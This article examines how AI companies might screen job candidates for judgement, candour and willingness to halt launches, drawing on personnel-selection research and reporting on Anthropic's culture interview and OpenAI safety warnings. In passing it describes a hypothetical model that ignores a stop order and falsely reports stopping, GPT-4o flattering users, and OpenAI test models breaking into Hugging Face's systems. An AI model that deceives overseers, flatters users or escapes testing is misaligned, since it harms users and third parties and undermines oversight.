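# Screening candidates for AI roles for judgement, candour and willingness to halt

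## What candour and willingness to halt mean, and how a screening test is judged

An AI company that screens candidates for judgement, candour and willingness to halt is trying to find out before hiring them whether they will recognise a danger, report it and stop work when the evidence calls for it. Some AI companies have begun to ask candidates how they would act if safety required giving up a launch, revenue or the value of their shares, and Anthropic holds a culture interview. The methods come from personnel selection, the branch of psychology that studies how employers choose staff. The field has more than a century of research behind it, but very little of that research concerns AI. No known study follows AI staff from hiring to a real decision to halt, so the evidence comes from other jobs, laboratories and simulations, and applies only partly to AI roles.

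### What an employer wants from a launch reviewer

A model at a hypothetical AI company cannot be released until a launch reviewer approves it. The day before the launch, the reviewer learns that in 3 of 200 test runs, the model continued a task after being told to stop, then reported that it had stopped. The cause may be a fault in the test. Every other result is good, journalists already have the announcement, and a rerun would take a week.

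The reviewer needs judgement, candour and willingness to halt. Judgement is the ability to tell which cases call for a halt. Three odd runs, for example, may mean a broken script or a model that deceives its operators. Candour here means volunteering accurate information that is unwelcome or could harm the speaker. The reviewer has to tell the launch team about the three runs, and perhaps add that she approved the test plan that nearly missed them. Willingness to halt is a readiness to stop or delay a training run, launch or operation when the evidence calls for it, despite the drawbacks. Here it means withholding her signature, even after the head of product phones her.

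A real launch went partly this way in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against these results and launched the update. It finished the rollout on a Friday, began withdrawing the update the following Monday, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

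More candid testers might not have changed much here, because some testers did speak up and OpenAI still went ahead. Their judgement was incomplete, since they had noticed a change in tone and style but nobody had flagged sycophancy by name. OpenAI's rules also mattered. At the time, it ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and it used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative. A reviewer's willingness to halt a launch achieves little if the company gives the reviewer no power to do so, and no hiring test can fix that.

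Screening also assumes that the qualities it tests for are dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way that persist across situations and time. Researchers use the term safety voice for speaking up about a hazard to prevent harm. *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) reviewed 48 articles on safety voice from fields such as healthcare, aviation and mountaineering, and counted 256 factors that researchers had linked to whether people speak up. The speaker's character is therefore probably one influence among many.

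### What candour is not

Safety voice and candour overlap but are not the same. A nurse who points out a wet floor is exercising safety voice, though she loses nothing by speaking up. An engineer who admits that a benchmark score came from a bug is being candid, even if no one's safety is at stake.

Candour requires more than honesty. If the head of product asks the reviewer whether the team ran every scheduled test, she can truthfully answer yes without mentioning the three runs. An interviewer who only checks whether a candidate's statements are true will not learn what the candidate would leave out.

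The conduct that integrity tests target is even further from candour and willingness to halt. OPM's *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, a guide from the US government's personnel agency, links a lack of integrity to theft, violence, sabotage, disciplinary problems and absenteeism. CUHK's *Integrity Tests*, a page of examples from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, includes a question on whether it is all right to steal office stationery if one is sure of not being caught. A reviewer who never steals could still keep quiet about a problem the day before a launch. Not stealing and speaking up might go together, but that would need evidence.

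Bluntness is a manner of speaking, and it is different from candour. A blunt colleague may say harsh things that are wrong or that carry no risk to him, while a soft-spoken one may send the email that delays the release. Interviewers should be especially careful not to confuse the two, because they can hear bluntness within an hour, but an occasion for candour may not arise for years.

### Why willingness to halt is of little use without judgement

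Signal detection theory, a tool from the psychology of perception, can separate the two. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* describes a decision-maker who forms an inner impression of the signal's strength and says "present" when that impression passes a threshold. Errors are unavoidable because real signals and noise produce overlapping impressions. For a launch reviewer, the signal is an unsafe launch, so stopping one is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and stopping a safe launch is a false alarm.

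Take two reviewers, with invented numbers. Reviewer A stops 80% of unsafe launches and 10% of safe ones. Reviewer B stops 80% and 40%. Two formulas separate how well each can tell the cases apart (d′) from how readily each calls a halt (c):

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 40% becomes −0.25 and 10% becomes −1.28. For A, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, about 2.1, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2, about 0.2. For B, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, about 1.1, and c is −(0.84 − 0.25)/2, about −0.3. In *Flowers in the Attic*, a study of people looking for faces and flowers in visual noise, a d′ of 0 means chance performance and a negative c means a bias towards reporting a signal. So B halts more readily than A and has worse judgement.

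A third invented reviewer, C, has exactly A's eye for danger and a much higher threshold.

| Reviewer (invented) | Unsafe launches stopped | Safe launches stopped | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| C | 50% | 1.7% | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Suppose 10 launches in 100 are unsafe. A stops 8 of them along with 9 safe launches, so nearly half of A's halts are right. B stops the same 8 along with 36 safe ones, so fewer than one in five of B's halts are right. A launch team that has had 36 needless delays has good reason to look for a way around B. C causes hardly any needless delay but lets five unsafe launches through. C lacks willingness to halt, and more training in reading test results would not change that.

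B's low threshold is not a fault in itself. The best threshold depends on how common unsafe launches are (p) and on what each kind of error costs. With the usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, it is

best c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a needless halt / cost of a missed one)] / d′

If one launch in ten is unsafe and a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, A's best c is about −1.1. At that setting A would stop nearly 99% of unsafe launches and a little over half of the safe ones. An employer who thinks the stakes are that high should want a reviewer who halts a lot, and should expect many needless delays. B is still a worse choice than A whatever the stakes, because B raises four times as many false alarms for the same hits.

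In an interview, therefore, a candidate who answers the question "would you stop a launch if safety required it?" reveals at most something about c, and B might well give the more stirring answer. A test that includes only cases where halting is right would give A and B the same score, 80%. To tell them apart, an employer has to include cases where the right decision is to go ahead.

### The methods

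Later evidence concerns five methods, and employers often combine them.

- In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers on a scale fixed in advance. OPM's *Developing Your Assessment Strategy* adds that the questions should link to skills the job requires. A launch reviewer might have to describe a time when she delayed something that her colleagues wanted.
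- In a work sample, the candidate does a piece of the job, for instance by reading a file of test results and writing a recommendation.
- A situational judgement test consists of short descriptions of situations at work. The candidate picks the best response or ranks the responses, as the Queensland Government puts it in its hiring guidance.
- An integrity test is a questionnaire built to predict theft, rule-breaking and other misconduct. Overt versions ask about dishonest acts outright; covert ones ask about personality traits that go with misconduct.
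- A personality questionnaire asks candidates to describe themselves. OPM's *Personality Tests* lists the targets as motivations, preferences, interests, emotional make-up and ways of dealing with people.

Psychologists divide screening methods into samples of the job and signs of an underlying trait. The clearest examples are work samples and personality questionnaires respectively, and a question about past behaviour is closer to a sample. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that samples predict overall job performance better than signs on average. That favours giving candidates real test results to review. But it is hard to see how anyone could sample the rest of the job, such as refusing a superior while one's own shares are at stake.

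A sample can also mislead by showing only a candidate's best effort. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what people do when they try their hardest, from typical performance over a long stretch. Their example of maximum performance is a US Army project in which soldiers carried out tasks such as fixing a broken radio while an observer ticked off the steps. Most soldiers will do their best for that short time, and so will most job candidates. But the employer wants to know how the reviewer will perform on the twentieth launch of the year, when the team is tired and no one is checking each step.

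### How to judge a method

Reliability, the first standard for judging a measure, is how far it gives the same result across raters, occasions or exercises. *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance* (Gottfredson, 1991) defines it more exactly as the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between people rather than error. More observations make a measure more reliable. In a study of supermarket cashiers that Sackett and colleagues cite, items scanned per minute in one week correlated .80 with the same count in another week, and an average over four weeks had a reliability of .95. For interviews and ratings, the important check is whether a second rater agrees, because one rater can consistently hold an opinion that others don't share.

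Validity is how strongly scores are related to the criterion, the later conduct that the method is meant to predict. Researchers usually report it as a correlation from 0 to 1. OPM's *Designing an Assessment Strategy* warns that a method can be reliable and have no validity at all. Bathroom scales, for example, give a steady reading that has no bearing on candour. An unreliable method cannot be valid, because a score that is mostly error can predict little.

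Error in the criterion also lowers the observed correlation. Sackett and colleagues report that the average reliability of performance ratings, measured by agreement between raters, is .46 for managerial jobs and .61 for others. Even a flawless test could correlate with one such rating only up to the square root of that reliability, or about .68 for managers. Researchers correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the same square root. An observed .20 becomes .29 with a reliability of .46 and .26 with .61. Because less reliable ratings lead to a larger upward correction, the higher of two reliability estimates is the more cautious choice.

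Researchers can test applicants, wait, and compare the scores with what the people hired later did, or they can test current staff and compare the scores with existing ratings. The second method is quicker, and about 80% of the studies in the summaries that Sackett and colleagues re-examined used it. Its weakness here is that current staff already have the job and so have less reason than applicants to polish their answers. An applicant asked about giving up a launch knows what the company hopes to hear.

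Studies of applicants have their own problem, range restriction. Hiring narrows the spread of scores, which lowers the correlation. If a company hires only people who say convincingly that they would halt, everyone it can later observe has a high score. The interview might have kept out dozens of people who would have approved an unsafe model, and the correlation among those hired could still be near zero.

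When the score was the only basis for hiring, a standard formula estimates the correlation among all applicants:

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

U is the spread of scores (the standard deviation) among applicants divided by the spread among those hired. If those spreads were 10 and 6, an observed correlation of .20 would become .32. This formula assumes that employers hire on one score, which they almost never do, and other cases need other formulas.

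For decades, researchers took the average correction for range restriction from studies of applicants and applied it to every study. The large majority of those studies had tested current staff, where Sackett and colleagues argue that restriction is usually slight, so published validities came out too high. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes this because employers often use their own staff to re-check tests already in use. Sackett and colleagues accept that restriction can matter in studies of current staff if the original basis for hiring correlates above .70 with the test and the employer took a tenth of applicants or fewer, but they think such cases are rare. A sought-after AI company that checked its safety interview on its own employees could easily meet both conditions.

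They advise an employer without good figures on the spread of applicants' scores to make no correction and to say that the result is probably an underestimate. A better course is to give applicants the test, leave the scores out of the hiring decision, and use them only to measure that spread.

### The criterion problem

All of this assumes there is a criterion worth predicting. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, traced the difficulty of finding one back to 1917. Researchers can check a test against a measure of job performance, but Gottfredson argues that there is generally no ultimate standard for checking that measure, and notes that critics have long accused researchers of using whatever measure was most readily available. At that time, the US military was developing at least 16 measures of technical proficiency alone. For most jobs, the most readily available measure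 is the supervisor's rating of overall performance. An AI company can therefore use a published validity for structured interviews, for example, to judge how well they predict such measures of overall performance, but not how well they predict halting.

Real halts are rare, but by the usual calculation a study needs about 85 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .3, and each of them would need to have faced a comparable decision. Each person's record will also contain few cases. A reviewer who has faced two unsafe launches and stopped both has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. *The Composite Effect Is Face-Specific in Young but Not Older Adults*, a study of face perception, replaces perfect scores with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases. Two out of two then counts as 75% and twenty out of twenty as 97.5%, so the correction affects the score much more when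 there are few cases.

Often no one finds out whether a halt was right. OpenAI learned that its testers had noticed a real problem because it released the update and saw the results. If it had held the update back on their word, it would have had good metrics and no public failure to weigh against them. Further testing can sometimes settle the question, but a launch that never happens causes no accident, so a correct halt can look the same as a needless one to the people who were waiting for the launch.

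The supervisor who rates the reviewer may be the person who wanted to launch, and may mark her down as slow or difficult. This is worse than ordinary unreliability. Gottfredson points out that a noisy criterion, given enough people, still leads researchers to the same tests as a precise one, provided that both measure the same kind of performance. Ratings from supervisors disappointed by a halted launch measure a different kind. A company that checked its interview against such ratings could end up selecting people who sign off on launches, even with a large sample and every correction in place.

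## How AI companies screen candidates today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case of an AI company that asks candidates about giving up money for safety. Nearly all the detail comes from journalists, and most of their sources were anonymous.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic puts candidates through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, The Decoder's summary of a May 2026 Bloomberg Businessweek report. One round, the culture interview, covers values, worldview and ethical dilemmas. Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company, and anyone who fails this round has almost no chance of an offer.

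On 24 August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reported that every candidate has the culture interview and that an employee nominated for the task conducts it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic one day gave up on AI for the sake of safety and its stock fell to zero as a result. Others remembered only a general question about safety trade-offs that could affect revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

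A former employee told Axios that the company suggests questions to interviewers but does not fully script them, which likely explains the differing memories. Less structured interviews like these usually predict job performance less well than structured ones. They also make candidates hard to compare. Someone who accepts a dip in revenue has agreed to much less than someone who accepts the stock becoming worthless, but both could get the same mark.

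Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, said in a video from about 2024 that the company had held the interview "since day one". The evidence for the stock question is weaker. It comes from the anonymous applicant, other people whom Axios describes as familiar with the process, and posts on Blind, a site where people discuss their employers anonymously. Two former employees said the question was not previously part of the interview, and some of the Blind posts place it in 2025, so it was probably added later.

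Most of the staff could have been asked even a question that new. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to Undercover Recruiter's *How to Get a Job at Anthropic in 2027*, a recruitment guide that cites the company's stock market filing. At least four in five of them therefore joined after 2024.

Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, lists "Put the mission first" as a principle and describes the mission as the final arbiter in decisions. The page describes live coding for technical roles and conversational interviews for other roles, but it doesn't mention the culture interview or any scoring scale. Anthropic gives no feedback on interviews, so candidates who fail can't work out the standard from experience either.

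### What the stock question measures

In the version the applicant recalled, someone else has already ordered the halt and the candidate only has to accept the loss. A launch reviewer has to order the halt herself, perhaps based on three odd test runs and with the head of product on the phone. A person could be content to lose money because of the chief executive's decision and still be unable to order a halt herself.

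The question also doesn't test judgement, because the imaginary company stops for safety reasons and the candidate can assume that stopping was right. An interviewer could come closer to testing it by describing what the tests found, then changing the findings until the candidate says they would have carried on.

One candidate posted on Blind about telling an interviewer, "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0". The candidate wanted to do the most good and remain ethical while building a sustaining business, and thought the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. The post as Axios quotes it does not include the outcome, so the interviewer's manner is the only evidence of how the answer was received.

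If the interviewer did mark that answer down, the company penalised something close to candour. Another candidate with the same feelings could have claimed to be at peace with the loss and scored better. People can also accept a loss and still be unhappy about it. A reviewer may hate what she loses through a delay and still refuse to sign off, so asking candidates what they would do would be more useful than asking how they would feel.

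The question is easier to defend as a warning to candidates. Someone who has heard in an interview that the company might give up its business has less reason to feel cheated if it does. Some people who care mainly about the shares may withdraw. Neither effect depends on the interviewer reading the answer correctly, though there is no published evidence that either happens.

*Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the initial share price when Anthropic went public in November 2026. The typical stake was probably smaller, because an estimated 598 employees other than the founders became worth more than $100 million each, which pulls up the average. Candidates who say in an interview that they would give up such a stake don't own it yet, but an employee who has to stop a launch three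 years later may lose that much money by doing so.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So far there is no clear example of the company accepting a comparable loss. Axios points out that Anthropic lost government contracts after refusing the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and that it limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. But the Claude app rose to first place in the US app charts after the military dispute, and it is unclear whether either decision reduced overall revenue.

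Asking about a moral quandary is probably more useful than asking about feelings, because an account of past behaviour is closer to a sample of the job. A candidate who once held back a product can explain what she found, who objected and how the decision affected her. But candidates choose their own stories, and may choose one that has little to do with product launches, such as a quandary about a friend's secret. Many people early in their careers have also never had the power to stop anything.

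Follow-up questions may help to check such stories. Exponent, a company that sells interview preparation, tells candidates that interviewers often ask about decisions they would now handle differently, and may probe a single answer for several minutes. Keeping an invented story consistent for that long takes some skill, much more than keeping up an opinion about a hypothetical stock price.

### Who applies, and how they prepare

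Some selection happens before any interview, because people choose where to apply. Dario Amodei says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice at the company. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. If he is right about their reasons, a larger share of applicants may care about safety at Anthropic than elsewhere, which would leave its interviewers fewer people to screen out.

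Amodei's evidence, though, is what people told him after accepting his offer. The money also attracts people, with salaries of up to $850,000 before equity, according to The Decoder. An applicant who wants the money has good reason to talk about the mission, and a source told Axios that Amodei himself has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

Some applicants pay for private coaching. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, puts the price at more than $4,000, and The Decoder gives an average of $4,600 among buyers, both citing Bloomberg. Some of the coaches are current OpenAI and Anthropic employees who work anonymously. Aline Lerner, who founded the preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars could raise a salary by $200,000. The reports do not separate coaching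 for the culture interview from coaching for technical rounds, and the technical coaching may account for most of the spending.

Preparation can also be free. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) encourages candidates to practise their answers with Claude and to ask it what Anthropic values in candidates. They may not use AI during live interviews unless the company allows it, or use Claude to make up experiences. A candidate can therefore rehearse an answer to the stock question without breaking any rule. The question has been in the press since August 2026, so few serious applicants will be hearing it for the first time. Whether rehearsal lets unsuitable people through depends on how well interviewers can detect faking.

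### Other AI organisations

The Decoder describes Anthropic's culture interviews as more intense than those at other companies, which implies that others hold something similar. These accounts don't cover what OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI ask candidates. Nor do they cover METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or the British government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic may be unusual in asking about its stock, or its candidates may just be the ones who talked to reporters.

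Job descriptions are also evidence, because they set out how much power the successful candidate will have. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to reduce harms from its technology, including to users' mental health and to cybersecurity. Fortune (2025) reports that the job pays $555,000 a year plus equity, and that chief executive Sam Altman warned it would be "a stressful job". According to OpenAI's listing, the person hired leads the development of tests for dangerous capabilities, oversees safeguards and makes sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions".

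Someone who informs a launch decision but doesn't make it needs judgement to interpret the results and candour to present them. Willingness to halt matters most in whoever decides. The equity also creates a conflict of interest, because a halt that lowers the company's value also lowers the pay of the person whose findings led to it.

### When OpenAI staff warned

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its most advanced models closely enough during tests. According to the employees, executives answered that testing had to go as fast as possible to keep the models' release on schedule, and OpenAI added no safety protocols at the time. Enikos' *OpenAI*, a Greek news article, summarises the New York Times investigation that reported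 this.

In November 2026 Reuters reported, in an article that NDTV republished, that staff had started taking security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Its sources were five people familiar with the matter. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Most of the warnings were about theft of secrets. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he later shared with some board members. Three of the sources made a complaint more closely related to the summer's events. They said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments, or sandboxes, where researchers stress-test new models.

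OpenAI disputes that it ignores its staff. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that OpenAI is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. Widmann said its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The company says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. The move came after the Hugging Face break-in, so it is weak evidence that the earlier warnings had any effect.

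OpenAI staff also faced an actual decision about whether to halt. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring alert reached the on-call staff in June 2026, that they decided the evaluation did not need to stop, and that OpenAI later conceded some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In signal detection terms this looks like a miss, but we can't tell from one miss whether the staff had poor judgement or a high threshold for stopping. They may have misread the alert, or they may have understood it and been reluctant to interrupt the work.

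An employer that hires candid people loses the benefit if they leave. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned after more than three years and called its safety culture broken in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but that the pace inside the company made this almost impossible. However, OpenAI's management does sometimes yield to employees. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, reported one case using internal Slack messages.

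If the unnamed sources are right, OpenAI already employed people who would bring unwelcome news to executives and the board. The reports do not describe how the company selected them, so we can't credit its interviews for finding them. The reports also don't count the employees who noticed the same problems and kept quiet, whom a screening test would need to identify. The two who emailed had no power to stop the tests, and hiring more people like them might have led to more emails without changing the schedule. To change the outcome by hiring, OpenAI would have needed different people among the executives who replied.

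Such reports are even less informative about judgement, because journalists start from an incident and look for the warnings that came before it. Suppose employees sent 40 warnings in a year and 2 of them preceded a break-in. Those 2 would make the news, but anyone assessing the employees' judgement would also need to see the other 38 and know how many of them described real dangers that somebody fixed in time.

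### The missing follow-up

No AI company is known to have published a study linking candidates' interview scores to their later conduct. Anthropic has much of the raw material for one. It uses Claude to transcribe interviews and analyse hiring metrics, though not to make hiring decisions, and it has hired thousands of people since 2024. Its researchers could have raters score the old transcripts without knowing which interviewers had written a candidate off or which candidates did well, then check which employees later reported a bad result of their own or objected to a launch. The comparison would leave out candidates who failed the culture interview. The transcripts would also lack a common question, since some would concern a stock falling to zero and others a fall in revenue.

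## How well tests and interviews predict conduct at work

Employers outside AI have often compared candidates' test and interview results with how they later did at work, a follow-up that AI companies lack. Psychologists pool the resulting correlations in meta-analyses. Many of these studies rely on supervisor ratings, which Schroder, Ingold and colleagues (2025) describe in *Blind Spots in Assessing and Predicting Key Dimensions of Job Performance* as the typical measure of how well people do their core tasks. Other studies look at misconduct such as theft and absenteeism. A launch reviewer who keeps quiet about three odd test runs could still have good ratings and no record of misconduct, so none of the figures below is an estimate of how well tests and interviews predict willingness to halt.

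Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 summary is a much-cited source of such figures. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) recalculated the 1998 estimates and added methods the summary had left out. The table shows estimated correlations with overall job performance.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Lower 80% value |
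|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Situational judgement test | none | .26 | .11 to .13 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .21 | .02 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

Validity varies from one setting to another, so the last column gives a figure that validity should exceed in about nine settings in ten. For structured interviews, validity runs from .18 to .66 in the middle 80% of settings, and Sackett and colleagues would rather people read the average as ".42, plus or minus .24". Situational judgement tests have two figures in that column because candidates are asked for the best response in some tests and for what they would do in others. Both kinds average .26.

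Part of the variation probably comes from how carefully employers build their methods. An older meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues cite looked at assessment centres, where several assessors watch candidates do job exercises. Ratings predicted performance better when psychologists and managers assessed together than when either group worked alone. Anthropic's culture interview, which has suggested questions but no full script, probably belongs between the structured and unstructured rows.

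A cautious employer might choose a method by its lower value instead of its average. By that standard, the best choice is a biographical questionnaire with data-based scoring, which has an average of .38 and a lower value of .26. Researchers build one by finding out which answers went with good performance among earlier staff and giving those answers the most points. This requires a large group of people whose outcomes are known. An AI company could assemble such a group for overall performance, but could hardly do so for willingness to halt.

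### What a correlation of .42 is worth

A formula turns these correlations into chances. Take a candidate whose interview score is in the top half. If scores and later performance together follow a normal distribution, the chance that her performance is also in the top half is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The reasoning is geometric. In standard units, performance equals r × score plus √(1 − r²) × everything else that affects it. Plot the score on one axis and everything else on the other, and the candidates form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction. Those with above-average scores fill half the circle, an angle of π. The ones among them who also perform above average fill a slice with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and dividing that by π gives the formula.

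When two candidates take a structured interview of average validity, the one who scores higher has a 64% chance of being the better performer at work. The chance is 56% with an average unstructured interview and 50% when picking by coin toss. Structured interviews range in validity from .18 to .66. At the bottom of that range they do no better than the average unstructured interview, and at the top the chance is 73%.

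Employers who can turn away most applicants get more out of the same interview. If a company hires only the top tenth of scorers, a validity of .42 puts the average hire about 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.33 at a validity of .19. A sought-after AI company can be this selective, so it has good reason to interview carefully. But even at .42, about one in five of those hires would perform below the average applicant. That may be tolerable when hundreds of people share the work, but it is much less tolerable when one person approves launches.

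Combining methods also improves prediction. Sackett and colleagues estimate that a structured interview, a biographical questionnaire and tests of integrity, cognitive ability, conscientiousness and situational judgement would together reach a validity of .61, or 71% by the formula. The interview gets the largest weight and the integrity test the second largest. Situational judgement gets a slightly negative weight, so it adds little once an employer has the other five scores. If the employer drops the cognitive test, which has the largest gaps in average score between groups, validity falls only to .56.

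### Why the estimates fell

Most methods that ranked high in 1998 still do, but their average correlations are typically .10 to .20 lower. Much of the drop comes from removing corrections for range restriction that Sackett and colleagues consider unjustified. In the earlier example, the correction raised a correlation from .20 to .32. If the study had tested current staff and hiring had not narrowed their range of scores, all of the extra .12 would be inflation.

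Newer data also lowered the estimate for cognitive ability. The 1998 figure rested on studies now at least 50 years old. A later meta-analysis by Griebe and others, reported in Sackett and colleagues' 2023 update, pooled 113 studies from this century and found .23 after corrections, lower even than the revised .31. The suggested reason is that fewer people work in manufacturing and more work in teams, so supervisors now judge cooperation as well as output.

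Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, reject the case against correcting studies of current staff for range restriction. On their reading, that case assumes restriction matters only if the original hiring criterion correlated about .90 with the test and the employer hired 30% of applicants or fewer. They argue that a correlation of .90 is not implausible, that hiring 30% or fewer is not extreme, and that Sackett and colleagues' method underestimates restriction.

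Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, cite older meta-analyses in which studies of applicants and studies of current staff found about the same observed validity. If hiring narrowed the range of scores much more in the applicant studies, those studies should have found lower validity. This is a fair point, but applicants and staff also differ in other ways, such as how hard they try and how much they gain by faking, and these differences could offset the effect of narrower scores. Oh and colleagues would estimate the spread of scores among applicants from national norms and reduce it by a set amount, which they think is better than assuming no restriction.

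Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) reply in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction whenever researchers have the information it requires. The studies in a meta-analysis usually lack details of how the employer first chose its staff. Sackett and colleagues consider severe restriction rare, so they expect leaving out the correction to make the average only a little too low.

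How much hiring narrows the spread of scores probably differs by method. Oh and colleagues put the spread among staff at about 90% of the spread among applicants for personality traits, and about 70% for cognitive tests. A company interested in candour would mostly be using personality measures, which hiring restricts less, although Oh and colleagues warn that even 90% can call for a substantial correction. For interviews, returning the validity estimate from .42 to the 1998 figure of .51 would raise the estimated chance that a candidate who interviews in the top half also performs in the top half from 64% to 67%. The gap between a good structured interview and a poor one is several times as large.

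Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower estimates but calls the use of any corrected validity for selection "a dubious practice". The revised figures still include a correction for unreliable performance ratings, so an employer who compares interview scores with actual ratings should expect a lower correlation than the table suggests.

### Why samples of the job do better than general traits

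Structured interviews, job knowledge tests, data-scored biographical questionnaires, work samples and assessment centres have the highest average correlations with performance, and all are specific to a job. In their update, Sackett and colleagues raised the estimate for assessment centres from .29 to .33 because employers use them mainly for managers, whose performance ratings are less reliable.

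Personality questionnaires also predict better when the items ask how people behave at work instead of in general. The estimate for conscientiousness rises from .21 to .25, and the one for emotional stability from .09 to .23. For conscientiousness, the work-specific estimate also varies much less from one setting to another. Someone who is careful with money may still be careless with test logs, and a question about test logs is more likely to reveal that.

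Psychologists expect a measure to predict conduct better the more closely it resembles that conduct. This is a reason to ask a candidate for launch reviewer about times when she stopped or delayed something, rather than whether she is a principled person.

The same principle limits how far the rankings apply to halting. A work sample predicts overall performance because its tasks make up much of the job. Reading a file of test results would sample the reviewer's judgement, and writing a recommendation might sample some candour. An assessment centre could also have an actor playing the head of product phone during the exercise to argue for the launch. That would come closer to the hard part of the job, though the candidate would know that no real launch or shares were at stake.

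Work samples and job knowledge tests suit only candidates who already have the relevant skills. For new graduates, an employer has to use interviews and questionnaires that don't depend on experience. Sackett and colleagues say the literature can't show whether structured interviews and biographical questionnaires predict equally well for experienced and inexperienced candidates. With beginners, an interviewer would have to ask about smaller decisions than halting a launch, such as withdrawing a flawed result from a group project.

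Situational judgement tests are another option for beginners, and some are cheap to build. In a single-response test, the candidate reads one account of how somebody handled a work situation and rates that person's response. A company could base these accounts on its own past launches. Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*, pooled 20 results from 3,685 people and found a correlation of .18 with job performance, or .20 after correction. Most of the studies took place in laboratories where little depended on the answers. Candidates may also find it much easier to recognise that a colleague was right to delay a launch than to delay one themselves.

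### What interviewers are actually rating

An interview can predict performance well without measuring the trait the employer has in mind. *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews* sorted 338 ratings from 47 interview studies by what the interviewers were trying to assess. They most often tried to assess basic personality and social skills, followed by mental capability and job knowledge. Highly structured interviews tended to assess different qualities from those with little structure.

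The .42 for structured interviews is therefore an average over interviews about many different things, so an AI company can't use it to judge whether a mark for candour predicts candour. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a meta-analysis of the validity of interviews for separate traits and skills. It covers task performance and contextual performance, the latter meaning helping colleagues and supporting the organisation beyond one's formal duties. Contextual performance can include speaking up, but also staying late to get a launch out on time.

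A company could run a simple check on its candour marks without waiting for a real launch decision. Two interviewers see each candidate separately and mark candour, judgement and likeability. If the two interviewers' candour marks agree no more closely than each interviewer's own marks for candour and likeability, the candour mark probably reflects a general impression of the candidate. Failing the check would be a good reason to stop using the mark, though passing it would not show that the mark predicts anything.

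### The dispute over integrity tests

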